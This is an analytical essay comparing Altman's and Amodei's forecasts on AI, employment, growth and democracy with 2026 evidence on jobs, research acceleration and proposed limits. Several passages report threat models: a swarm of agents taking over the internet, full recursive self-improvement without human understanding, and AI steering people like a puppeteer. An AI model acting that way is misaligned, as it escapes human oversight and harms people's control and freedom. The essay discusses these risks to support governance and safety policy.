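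Amodei is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch. AI already handles a lot of customer service, and many people say it is easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. When his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found Claude better than her doctors at both bedside manner and diagnosis. Optimists reply that people who become richer will spend more on teachers, trainers, craftsmen and good restaurants. They may well be right, but Amodei is asking the much harder question of whether such work could employ nearly everyone.

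His last reply is about comparative advantage, the principle he had relied on in 2024. He now says that it starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could make trading with people not worthwhile. Suppose a human bookkeeper competes with an AI that does an hour of her work for 20 cents. If it costs 30 cents an hour to run the payroll and check her figures, a company would spend more by hiring her than by using the AI, even if she worked for nothing. Workers can suffer long before that point. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that a labor market can keep people employed and still become structurally worse for them.

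Amodei's remedies are also meant to gain time. He wants better data on which jobs AI affects, and wants AI companies to steer their customers toward getting more done with the same staff rather than cutting jobs. He suggests that rich companies might keep paying employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. He thinks governments will ultimately have to act, mainly through progressive taxes, and he tells billionaires that if they don't support a good tax they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

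The only tax Amodei had described in any detail would do little to replace wages. In 2025 he suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model should go to the government for redistribution, and Axios wrote that this could raise trillions of dollars. In the 2026 essay he imagines a company that supplies a quarter of all labor at a fifth of what people cost, and so earns about $3 trillion a year. Four such companies would do all paid work. A 3% tax on their revenue would raise $360 billion a year, or about $1,400 for each American adult if the United States collected all of it. Altman had promised nearly ten times as much per adult in his 2021 plan.

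### When AI arrives and when people feel it

Amodei thinks AI more capable than everyone may be only one to two years away, but he allows up to five years for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. He explains the gap in footnote 7 of the 2026 essay, where he separates the arrival of the technology from its effects on society and says that many of those effects, good and bad, "may take a few years longer to occur".

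Counting from January 2026, powerful AI would arrive between January 2027 and January 2028. Amodei doesn't say whether his range for the disruption still runs from the original interview or restarts in January 2026. In the first case, the disruption would come between May 2026 and May 2030, and in the second, about eight months later. The early end of either range comes before powerful AI could have had a few years to spread, so disruption that early must depend on weaker systems.

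The footnote corrects the common mistake of taking a calm labor market as proof that the technology has stalled. It also makes the forecast harder to test before 2030, as does a change in wording. In 2025 Amodei said that AI "could" wipe out half of these jobs, whereas in the footnote he writes that AI "will disrupt" half of them. "Will" is stronger than "could", but AI can disrupt a job without eliminating it.

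A lag of a few years is very short by historical standards. AT&T, for example, took nearly a century to automate its operators' work. Altman allowed "a few decades" for a new social contract, so if Amodei is right about the lag, people will lose their jobs much faster than Altman expects countries to decide how to support them.

### Critics of the premise and the author

All of this depends on powerful AI arriving soon. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the essay, objects that he doesn't mention robust generalization, abstraction or world models, which are internal representations of how the world works. It argues that there are significant obstacles to AI that is smarter than top humans in most fields, works alone for long periods and coordinates many copies of itself. This challenges Amodei's dates more than his reasoning about jobs. If the obstacles take twenty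 years to overcome, his four reasons would apply twenty years later, although the slower pace would weaken the one about speed.

Tax Research UK called the essay "rambling and in desperate need of a decent edit", but fairly summarized its main point, that AI is gaining power before society has built the institutions to use it safely. Quartz focused more on Amodei's position, describing the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

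Amodei has something to gain from his forecast. His calculation of a company earning $3 trillion a year by replacing workers is a warning to employees, but an investor could read it as an estimate of market size. But he has also called for taxes on himself and on AI companies, and an executive who only wanted customers would be unlikely to talk about mass unemployment. His motives are mixed enough that they don't help much in judging the forecast.

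### The two essays side by side

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the short term | Comparative advantage keeps almost everyone in work | The shock is unprecedented, and comparative advantage offers weak protection |
| Who might become an "underclass" | People who refuse to use AI | People whose abilities AI overtakes first |
| Democracy | People will have to fight for it | It also depends on citizens being economically useful |
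| Economic growth | 20% a year is a dream scenario for poor countries | 10–20% a year may be possible, with no mention of poor countries |
| An AI that guides a person's life | A promising "AI coach" | Possibly a puppeteer |
| Human purpose | It doesn't require being the best at anything | The same, but society may handle the change badly |

In 2024, Amodei's main worry about democracy was autocrats with better propaganda and surveillance. "The Adolescence of Technology" repeats that worry and adds that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. If the economy stops needing most people, he writes, the "implicit social contract of democracy may stop working", and a few very rich people could control policy without breaking any law. He had said much the same to Axios in May 2025.

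Amodei measures the danger against John D. Rockefeller's fortune, which came to about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote the essay. Oil states partly support Amodei's argument, since rulers who live off oil need less from their citizens and often ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so economic leverage isn't the only thing that protects voters.

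Amodei's picture of everyday life also became stranger. In 2024 he wrote that after AI had cured most mental illness, the world would perhaps "not be visibly different on the outside". In 2026 he expected "a very weird world to live in", with billions of intelligences much smarter than people. He gave illustrations without estimating their likelihood. An AI might invent a religion and convert millions, or most people might become addicted to AI in some way. An AI might also watch someone's every move and tell them what to do and say, giving them a "good" life without freedom or pride in what they achieve. The "AI coach" he had described earlier would also have studied a person's interactions, but to help them improve.

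In "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026), Amodei misdescribes his earlier view of growth when he writes that "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. In that 2024 essay, the 20% was a dream for developing countries, which, unlike the United States, can catch up by copying existing technology. In 2026 he assumes such growth for the whole economy, and he relies on the resulting wealth when he proposes to tax the winners and pay the losers. At 10% a year an economy doubles in about seven years, and at 20% in less than four.

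His account of human purpose hardly changes, though he adds that society will have to break the link between economic value and self-worth.

### A change of mind or a change of subject

UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* describes the later essay as a pivot from an optimistic blueprint to something more urgent and sober. Zvi found it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Amodei also sees the two essays as consistent, saying that the first described a civilization that had dealt with the risks and the second describes the dangerous passage to it.

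Most of the evidence supports Amodei. His 2024 and 2026 essays differ less than they seem to if a reader remembers only the cures in the first and the dangers in the second. In 2024 he wrote that he would probably go on talking mostly about risks, that the triumph of democracy was perhaps not even likely, and that the present economy would stop making sense in the long run. In 2026 he still hopes for a century of progress in a decade.

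The short-term forecast for jobs is the exception. Unemployment of 10–20% is incompatible with Amodei's expectation in the 2024 essay that almost everyone would stay in work. The essays' different subjects can't explain this, because in the economic part of the later essay he also assumes that people have solved the security risks. He may have kept the same theory and decided that AI would get through the comfortable middle stage much faster, but he had still changed his mind by May 2025 about what workers should expect.

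Amodei's emphasis shifted again in 2026. In May, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei was "changing the narrative", this time by appealing to Jevons' paradox. He had already used the paradox in January to describe the stage that farmers went through before machines took over nearly all of their work. In July, Fortune (2026) contrasted his warnings with the finding of Anthropic's own head of economics that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment.

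## The essays' dated predictions against events to December 2026

By early December 2026, neither Altman nor Amodei had clearly missed a dated prediction from these essays. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because several predictions are only that something "may" or "could" happen, which hardly any outcome would contradict, and many of the others run to 2030 or later. The table leaves out claims with no date or no measurable content, such as Altman's remark that most jobs will change more slowly than most people think.

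| Author and date | Prediction | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, effect on output unclear |
| Altman, February 2025 | People will mostly spend 2025 as they spent 2024 | End of 2025 | Probably met |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can figure out novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |
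| Altman, June 2025 | Robots that can do real-world tasks may arrive in 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | The 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways | End of 2039 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 | No deadline | Not arrived |
| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Period not begun |
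| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2030 | Not yet due, and far off so far |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI may arrive within one to two years | January 2028 | Not yet due |

### Whether powerful AI has arrived

Amodei's forecast for biology can't be proved wrong until powerful AI has existed for some years. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The best models don't meet that definition, because they still have trouble with fairly ordinary research work, although the proof of the Riemann hypothesis matches one of his examples of what powerful AI could do.

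*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These results come from one employer grading its own kind of work, and a model at 82% may be very useful. But Amodei's standard is far above a competent Epoch employee, so it is hard to argue that these models have met it.

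Ethan Mollick (2026), a business professor who writes about AI, sets a lower bar in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asks whether the model is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and answers "almost". He says the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts.

The definition also requires an AI that can work alone for days or weeks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei expects computer clusters to be large enough for the millions of copies only by about 2027.

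For now the answer depends on the field. Mathematicians already have something like Amodei's country of geniuses, while biologists and office managers do not.

### Novel insights and the Riemann hypothesis

On any reasonable reading, Altman's forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 came true with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for 167 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

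Alpöge guided the approach until, in words Zvi quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The division of credit is debatable, but Altman predicted systems that can figure out new insights and did not say they would do it without help.

Progress came first in mathematics, as Amodei's framework would suggest, because software can check a proof without waiting for cells to divide or patients to recover. That progress therefore supports his idea of marginal returns to intelligence much more than his prediction of a tenfold speed-up in biology.

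### Protein designs and the wait for trials

The most relevant biology result of 2026 is modest. On 24 November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins, a job biologists usually give to specialized AI, by reasoning and writing code. Specialized models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarizes a news report in *Nature*.

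An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory can try many designs. If every design had the same independent chance of binding, a laboratory that made 20 would have a 90% chance of getting at least one that binds. In practice, the chance varies because some targets are much harder than others. Binding is also only an early step. The protein still has to reach the right tissue, avoid provoking the immune system and treat the disease, and only trials in people can show whether it treats the disease.

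Those trials are still slow for drugs that AI helped to design. Rentosertib, a lung disease drug that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, was in human trials by early 2022. The company published results from a 71-patient, mid-stage trial more than three years later, in June 2025, and larger trials normally follow before approval. Patients in that trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, so most of the three years must have gone to other things, such as setting up trials, recruiting patients and analyzing results. This is only one drug, but it suggests that a good part of the delay comes from how people organize trials rather than from biology.

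### A twofold speed-up in AI research

The acceleration is clearest in AI research itself. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If taken at face value, these figures imply that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help.

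The figure of two is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Other evidence points the same way, with problems of its own:

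- Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April. It named reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the cause. That is a change of method, and a new method may give a boost that doesn't repeat.
- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he has to assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.
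- In a survey by METR (2026), people using AI tools said that the tools made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

The survey helps in judging the claim of Altman's unnamed scientists, who said in 2025 that AI had made them two or three times more productive. Their claim was believable if they meant that they worked faster, but speed overstates what an employer gains, which may be one reason their wages hadn't tripled. The survey's respondents also estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. So Altman may have been right that agents would materially change companies' output during 2025, but self-reports are poor evidence for it.

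A twofold speed-up fits Altman's statement that technological progress "will keep accelerating", at least within AI. It falls far short of his hypothetical of a decade's research in a year or a month, since at double speed a decade's research takes five years. METR's result fits less well with Amodei's tenth footnote, where he expected diminishing returns to blunt the effect of AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report most relevant here. The footnote is also mainly about the speed of science outside AI, which METR didn't measure.

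### Robots in 2027

"The Gentle Singularity" predicts that robots able to do tasks in the real world may arrive by the end of 2027. Altman's wording is so broad that the prediction is almost impossible to get wrong. Driving is a task in the real world, and driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities when he wrote the essay. A fairer test would be whether one robot can do many different jobs in buildings that nobody has prepared for it.

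Robots could arrive on Altman's schedule and still take many years to change how most people work or travel. Self-driving cars are a useful precedent. Kapoor and colleagues mention continuing resistance to them "despite their being safer than humans".

### Missing hires

Amodei's jobs forecast covered a range of one to five years from May 2025. The early end passed in May 2026 without unemployment reaching 10–20%, and the late end is May 2030. The first effects may be appearing in hiring, where they can easily go unrecorded in unemployment figures.

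Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, compared American white-collar employment with its 2005–19 trend. If the trend had continued, there would be about 33.4 million of these jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. Employment in these jobs has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, it was virtually unchanged.

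A comparison with an old trend can't show what caused the gap. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Both happened at about the same time as the spread of ChatGPT, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

Payroll records deal with some of this problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other jobs, while more experienced workers held steady. The study controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so expensive borrowing can't easily explain the result unless it led firms to cut AI-exposed beginners in particular. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead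 of assisting with it. This resembles the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which employers first stop opening new positions.

Other evidence on jobs is far less alarming. In the summer of 2026, the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 9% reported a promotion or other advancement related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, against about 200,000 AI-related layoffs, according to SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026).

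These two sources agree that AI hasn't destroyed jobs on balance, but they disagree about the scale of the losses. Three percent of roughly 160 million employed Americans is nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times The Economist's number of layoffs. Workers may blame AI for losses that their employers explain differently. Both figures count lost jobs, so they leave out graduates whom nobody hired, the group Amodei was most worried about.

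The totals are still small compared with Amodei's forecast of at least 10% unemployment. Even if AI had caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, and each meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate would be just under one percentage point higher.

### Elections, data centers and a voluntary accord

The essays contain almost no dated predictions about politics. Altman's "few decades" for a new social contract comes closest. But the events of 2026 can show how quickly institutions respond to AI and whether they still work in familiar ways.

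The US midterm elections on 3 November took a familiar form. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026). But Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An election held with today's AI is a poor test of Amodei's fear for democracy once powerful AI exists and the economy no longer needs most people.

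On the same day, voters opposed data centers in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). These votes are directly relevant to Altman's forecast that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. A local ban may only move a data center elsewhere, but dozens of bans make finding a site slower and more expensive. In 2024, Altman named "human will" as a requirement but did not discuss people who might be unwilling. Amodei's list of limiting factors did include such human constraints.

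The federal government acted faster than a legislature usually can. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. In December the White House said that six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The standards are due four months after the signing, which is enough time for about three new models at the six-week interval between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The government could move this quickly partly because the commitments are voluntary. A law would take longer, but it would bind companies that change their minds.

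### How people spend their days

Altman's forecast that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024 was an easy one, and it was probably right. The best test would be time diaries, in which people record what they did hour by hour. Dixon's survey is indirect evidence, since about 95% of the workers said they had not lost a job to AI since 2023. The survey did not cover evenings and weekends, or how many people now confide in a chatbot instead of a friend.

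His claim about the 2030s is harder to test, because surveys cannot easily measure whether people still love their families. They can measure hours spent with friends, but such habits can change slowly. The decline Stevenson reports averages a little more than two minutes a day each year. Researchers would have to survey people for several years to distinguish an effect of AI companions from a decline that began long before them.

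Some people have already changed their lives because of what they expect AI to do. According to SmarterArticles, The Guardian interviewed a software engineer who joined the police and a publicist who left to study comparative literature, neither of whom had been laid off. A few interviews can't show how common this is, but forecasts like Amodei's may speed up the changes they describe if enough people act on them early.

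### Whether people and organizations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues offer an explanation for these uneven results. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of its effects on society more than the technology will. The idea builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

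They contrast their position with "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside, and cite the compressed century as an example. This is only partly fair to Amodei. They describe him as expecting a century of progress in "the next few years", but his period starts when powerful AI arrives, and "Machines of Loving Grace" discusses clinical trials and other human constraints at length. Their real disagreement with him is over his expectation that intelligence will get around many of those constraints within a decade.

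They are just as critical of people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. In their view, pointing out that trials take years is only the start of the analysis. The next step is to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, or whether regulators could work differently. Amodei would agree with nearly all of this.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits. AI did best on a proof that software could verify, and METR's twofold speed-up comes largely from well-defined tasks, while every model failed at Epoch's everyday research work. This supports Altman's expectation in 2024 that most jobs would change slowly, and Amodei's that intelligence would run into other limits. It gives less support to Amodei's claim in 2026 that AI companies fix most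 weaknesses within months, although Epoch ran its test only once, so the result can't show how fast the gap is closing.

Slow effects on jobs and medicine don't yet show whether Amodei or Kapoor and colleagues are right, because Amodei also expects these effects to lag a few years behind the technology. Their predictions differ only once powerful AI exists. If it arrives by January 2028 and most entry-level office jobs are still there in May 2030, Amodei will have overestimated how quickly organizations change. Kapoor and colleagues will have underestimated that speed if AI has pushed unemployment above 10% by then.

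## 2026: Altman and Amodei on human inertia, complements and limits on AI's speed

During 2026 Altman came to think that people and companies take up AI more slowly than he had expected. By the end of November, he and Amodei also wanted limits on AI itself. These positions are compatible because millions of people have to change how they work before AI transforms an economy, but only a few thousand researchers have to do so before it speeds up AI research.

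### Labor, capital and falling prices

On 11 March, at a BlackRock infrastructure conference in Washington, Altman said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital. He said the balance changes if it is hard in many jobs "to outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. He offered no remedy, saying "I don't think anyone knows what to do", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*.

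Altman's worry hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, but he became less confident that he had the answer. He was much surer in 2021, when he set out his plan to tax companies and land, and was already more tentative in February 2025.

Altman also said that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", forcing society to find other ways to measure quality of life. GDP in current dollars is output multiplied by prices. If people bought 50% more of everything at half the price, GDP would fall by 25% even though everyone had more. Economists already adjust GDP for price changes. Debts are a bigger problem than the statistics, because they stay fixed in dollars. If wages fell by 5% a year along with prices, a household that spent 30% of its income on its mortgage would be spending 50% after ten years.

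Altman expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment". He said that AI agents would very soon handle tasks lasting several weeks, and that by late 2028 data centers might contain more cognitive capacity than all the people outside them. He had also met entrepreneurs in India trying to build companies with no employees. These remarks were much less even in tone than "The Gentle Singularity", though that essay did mention that whole classes of jobs would go away.

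### Slow governments and slow habits

In his June essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei illustrates the slowness of governments by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Two hobbits try to get him to defend his forest while an army is already cutting it down. The Decoder reported that Anthropic published two policy frameworks with the essay. One calls for binding audits of the most advanced models. The other deals with job losses, and Anthropic said it was prepared to back that framework with significant funding.

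In 2024 Amodei listed government behavior among the things that would delay AI's benefits, but by June 2026 he was more worried that governments would respond too late to its dangers. Slow approval delays a new drug, but AI development doesn't slow down while a legislature takes two years over an AI law.

Altman told the podcaster David Senra on 23 August that he had expected GPT-4 to shake up the software industry quickly when it appeared in 2023, and that he had been wrong about the speed. His explanation was that people keep doing what they did before, buying from the same companies and wanting tools that work in familiar ways. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the conversation, *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he says that everyone's timetables had been too aggressive. He was partly glad of the inertia, since it makes the transition smoother.

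Altman's main example was himself. He has Codex, an OpenAI agent that can do much of his computer work, yet he uses his computer much as he did 20 years ago. He copies text between messaging apps, keeps to-do lists and looks through his email for the message that is easiest to answer. He says he dislikes this but suspects he must secretly get some satisfaction from it. One person's habits are weak evidence about a whole economy, but few people have better access to AI or more reason to show it off, so it is not surprising if ordinary office workers are also slow to change.

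Altman's admission departs more from "The Gentle Singularity" than from "The Intelligence Age", which had already said in September 2024 that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. In "The Gentle Singularity", published in June 2025, he expected people to "assimilate new tools quickly" and thought life would feel manageable because they adapt so well. Fourteen months later, he gave people's slowness to adapt as his reason for expecting a smooth transition.

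Slow habits may not protect anyone for long, though, if Altman is right about why adoption is slow. He mostly blames product design and compares today's AI with the Palm Treo, a smartphone he used several years before the iPhone. He says the Treo had most of the technology but lacked the ideas that made people change their behavior. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, and about six years later most American adults owned a smartphone. If AI adoption depends on a similar product, it could stay slow for a while and then speed up within a few years. Altman also has a commercial reason to prefer this explanation, because OpenAI can fix a clumsy product more easily than a lack of demand.

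### Human judgment as a complement

Altman now names more human factors among the complements to AI. In 2024 he wrote mostly about chips and electricity and mentioned "human will" only in passing. In February 2025 he added that software agents would need a lot of supervision. Speaking to Senra, he named habits, better products and how much information an AI system has about its user. He still counts computing power among the main obstacles. He also thought that businesses with little connection to AI, such as sport, might become more valuable because people will want experiences that don't involve technology.

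In another note that year, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything "is not the future we want" (TechRadar, *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*). They thought doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and said human judgment was becoming more important as AI improved.

That could mean that judgment will stay with people because AI is bad at it, in which case employers will pay for it without encouragement. It could also mean that people will insist on keeping it even after AI becomes better at it, and then somebody has to enforce that choice against competitors who let AI decide. Danger and lack of fulfilment are reasons for people to insist, but they would not stop an entrepreneur from building a company with no employees. Even if every company kept a human in charge, one person's judgment might be enough to direct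 a great many agents.

OpenAI's Intelligence Age blog covers related subjects in "The eternal complement", published on 1 October, and "The future of the firm", published on 28 October. Ball says in the blog's first post that its articles generally give their authors' views, not OpenAI's positions, so they are poor evidence of what Altman now believes about complements.

### Amodei's speed limit

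Human inertia slows the use of AI, but it does little to slow a laboratory whose staff adopt each new model immediately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The July attack on Hugging Face had also alarmed him, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

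He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that the models are worth studying, he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

In the sequel of 30 November, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarizes them:

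1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block both their release and their training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do.
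4. A waiting period would have to pass before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The fourth principle is the "speed limit". Amodei points out that AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example to write code that filters data, and he does not object to that. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

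Anthropic will initially wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that the wait could grow over time. The exemption for safety work makes sense but will be hard to police, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful.

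Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei says no particular incident caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have already moved from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

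### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI's statement of the same day contains a different kind of limit. OpenAI gives keeping people in control as the reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. Altman, Brockman and the company write that they look at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses". Through the commercial lens, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Through the national lens, countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The case for limits comes from the human lens, since people could lose their agency and freedom even if the companies and countries all did well.

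They propose two principles. First, "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Second, developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before AI crosses each new capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable.

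A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts real text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower score. Altman needed a unit for intelligence in "Three Observations" but didn't give one. Perplexity is convenient because developers already track it during training. Amodei credits OpenAI for the idea.

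Perplexity doesn't fit a limit "relative to people" very well, though. Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, so their lead at that task is weak evidence of how they compare with people in science or persuasion. Later training and better tools can also make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

Letting the limit rise with human capabilities creates another difficulty. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI's help, every new model makes people more capable and so justifies a higher limit for the next. The limit would then hold AI back very little unless somebody measured what people can do without AI.

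### How far the statements break with the essays

Altman ended "The Gentle Singularity" with "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence." This is a wish, so a call for limits doesn't contradict it, and someone who wants AI to advance uneventfully might well ask for limits on its speed. OpenAI also still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

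Altman's reasoning has changed more than what he wants. In June 2025 he wanted to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In the November statement, he and Brockman warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Alignment is therefore no longer enough reason to make superintelligence widely available. They add that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Altman did not state that condition in the earlier essays, and it fits poorly with his 2025 description of OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

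In 2024 Amodei relied on the slowness of hardware and experiments to keep AI development at a safe speed. In 2026 he no longer trusts those physical delays to be enough, and he wants a law to slow AI's improvement of AI. He could still believe that cancer research will run into the same limits as before.

His 2024 remark that society can absorb only so much change at once would have been a natural argument for a speed limit, but in September he argues mostly from alignment and security. He adds that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing". He also expects that progress "will still seem fast".

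| | OpenAI's statement | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | How smart AI becomes relative to people | How soon new models can help build later ones, and which models companies may train or deploy |
| Who would set the limit | AI laboratories, by agreement | Legislators and a qualified agency |
| When AI may go further | When safeguards are sufficient, and as people become more capable | When the wait is over, and safety and security have kept up |

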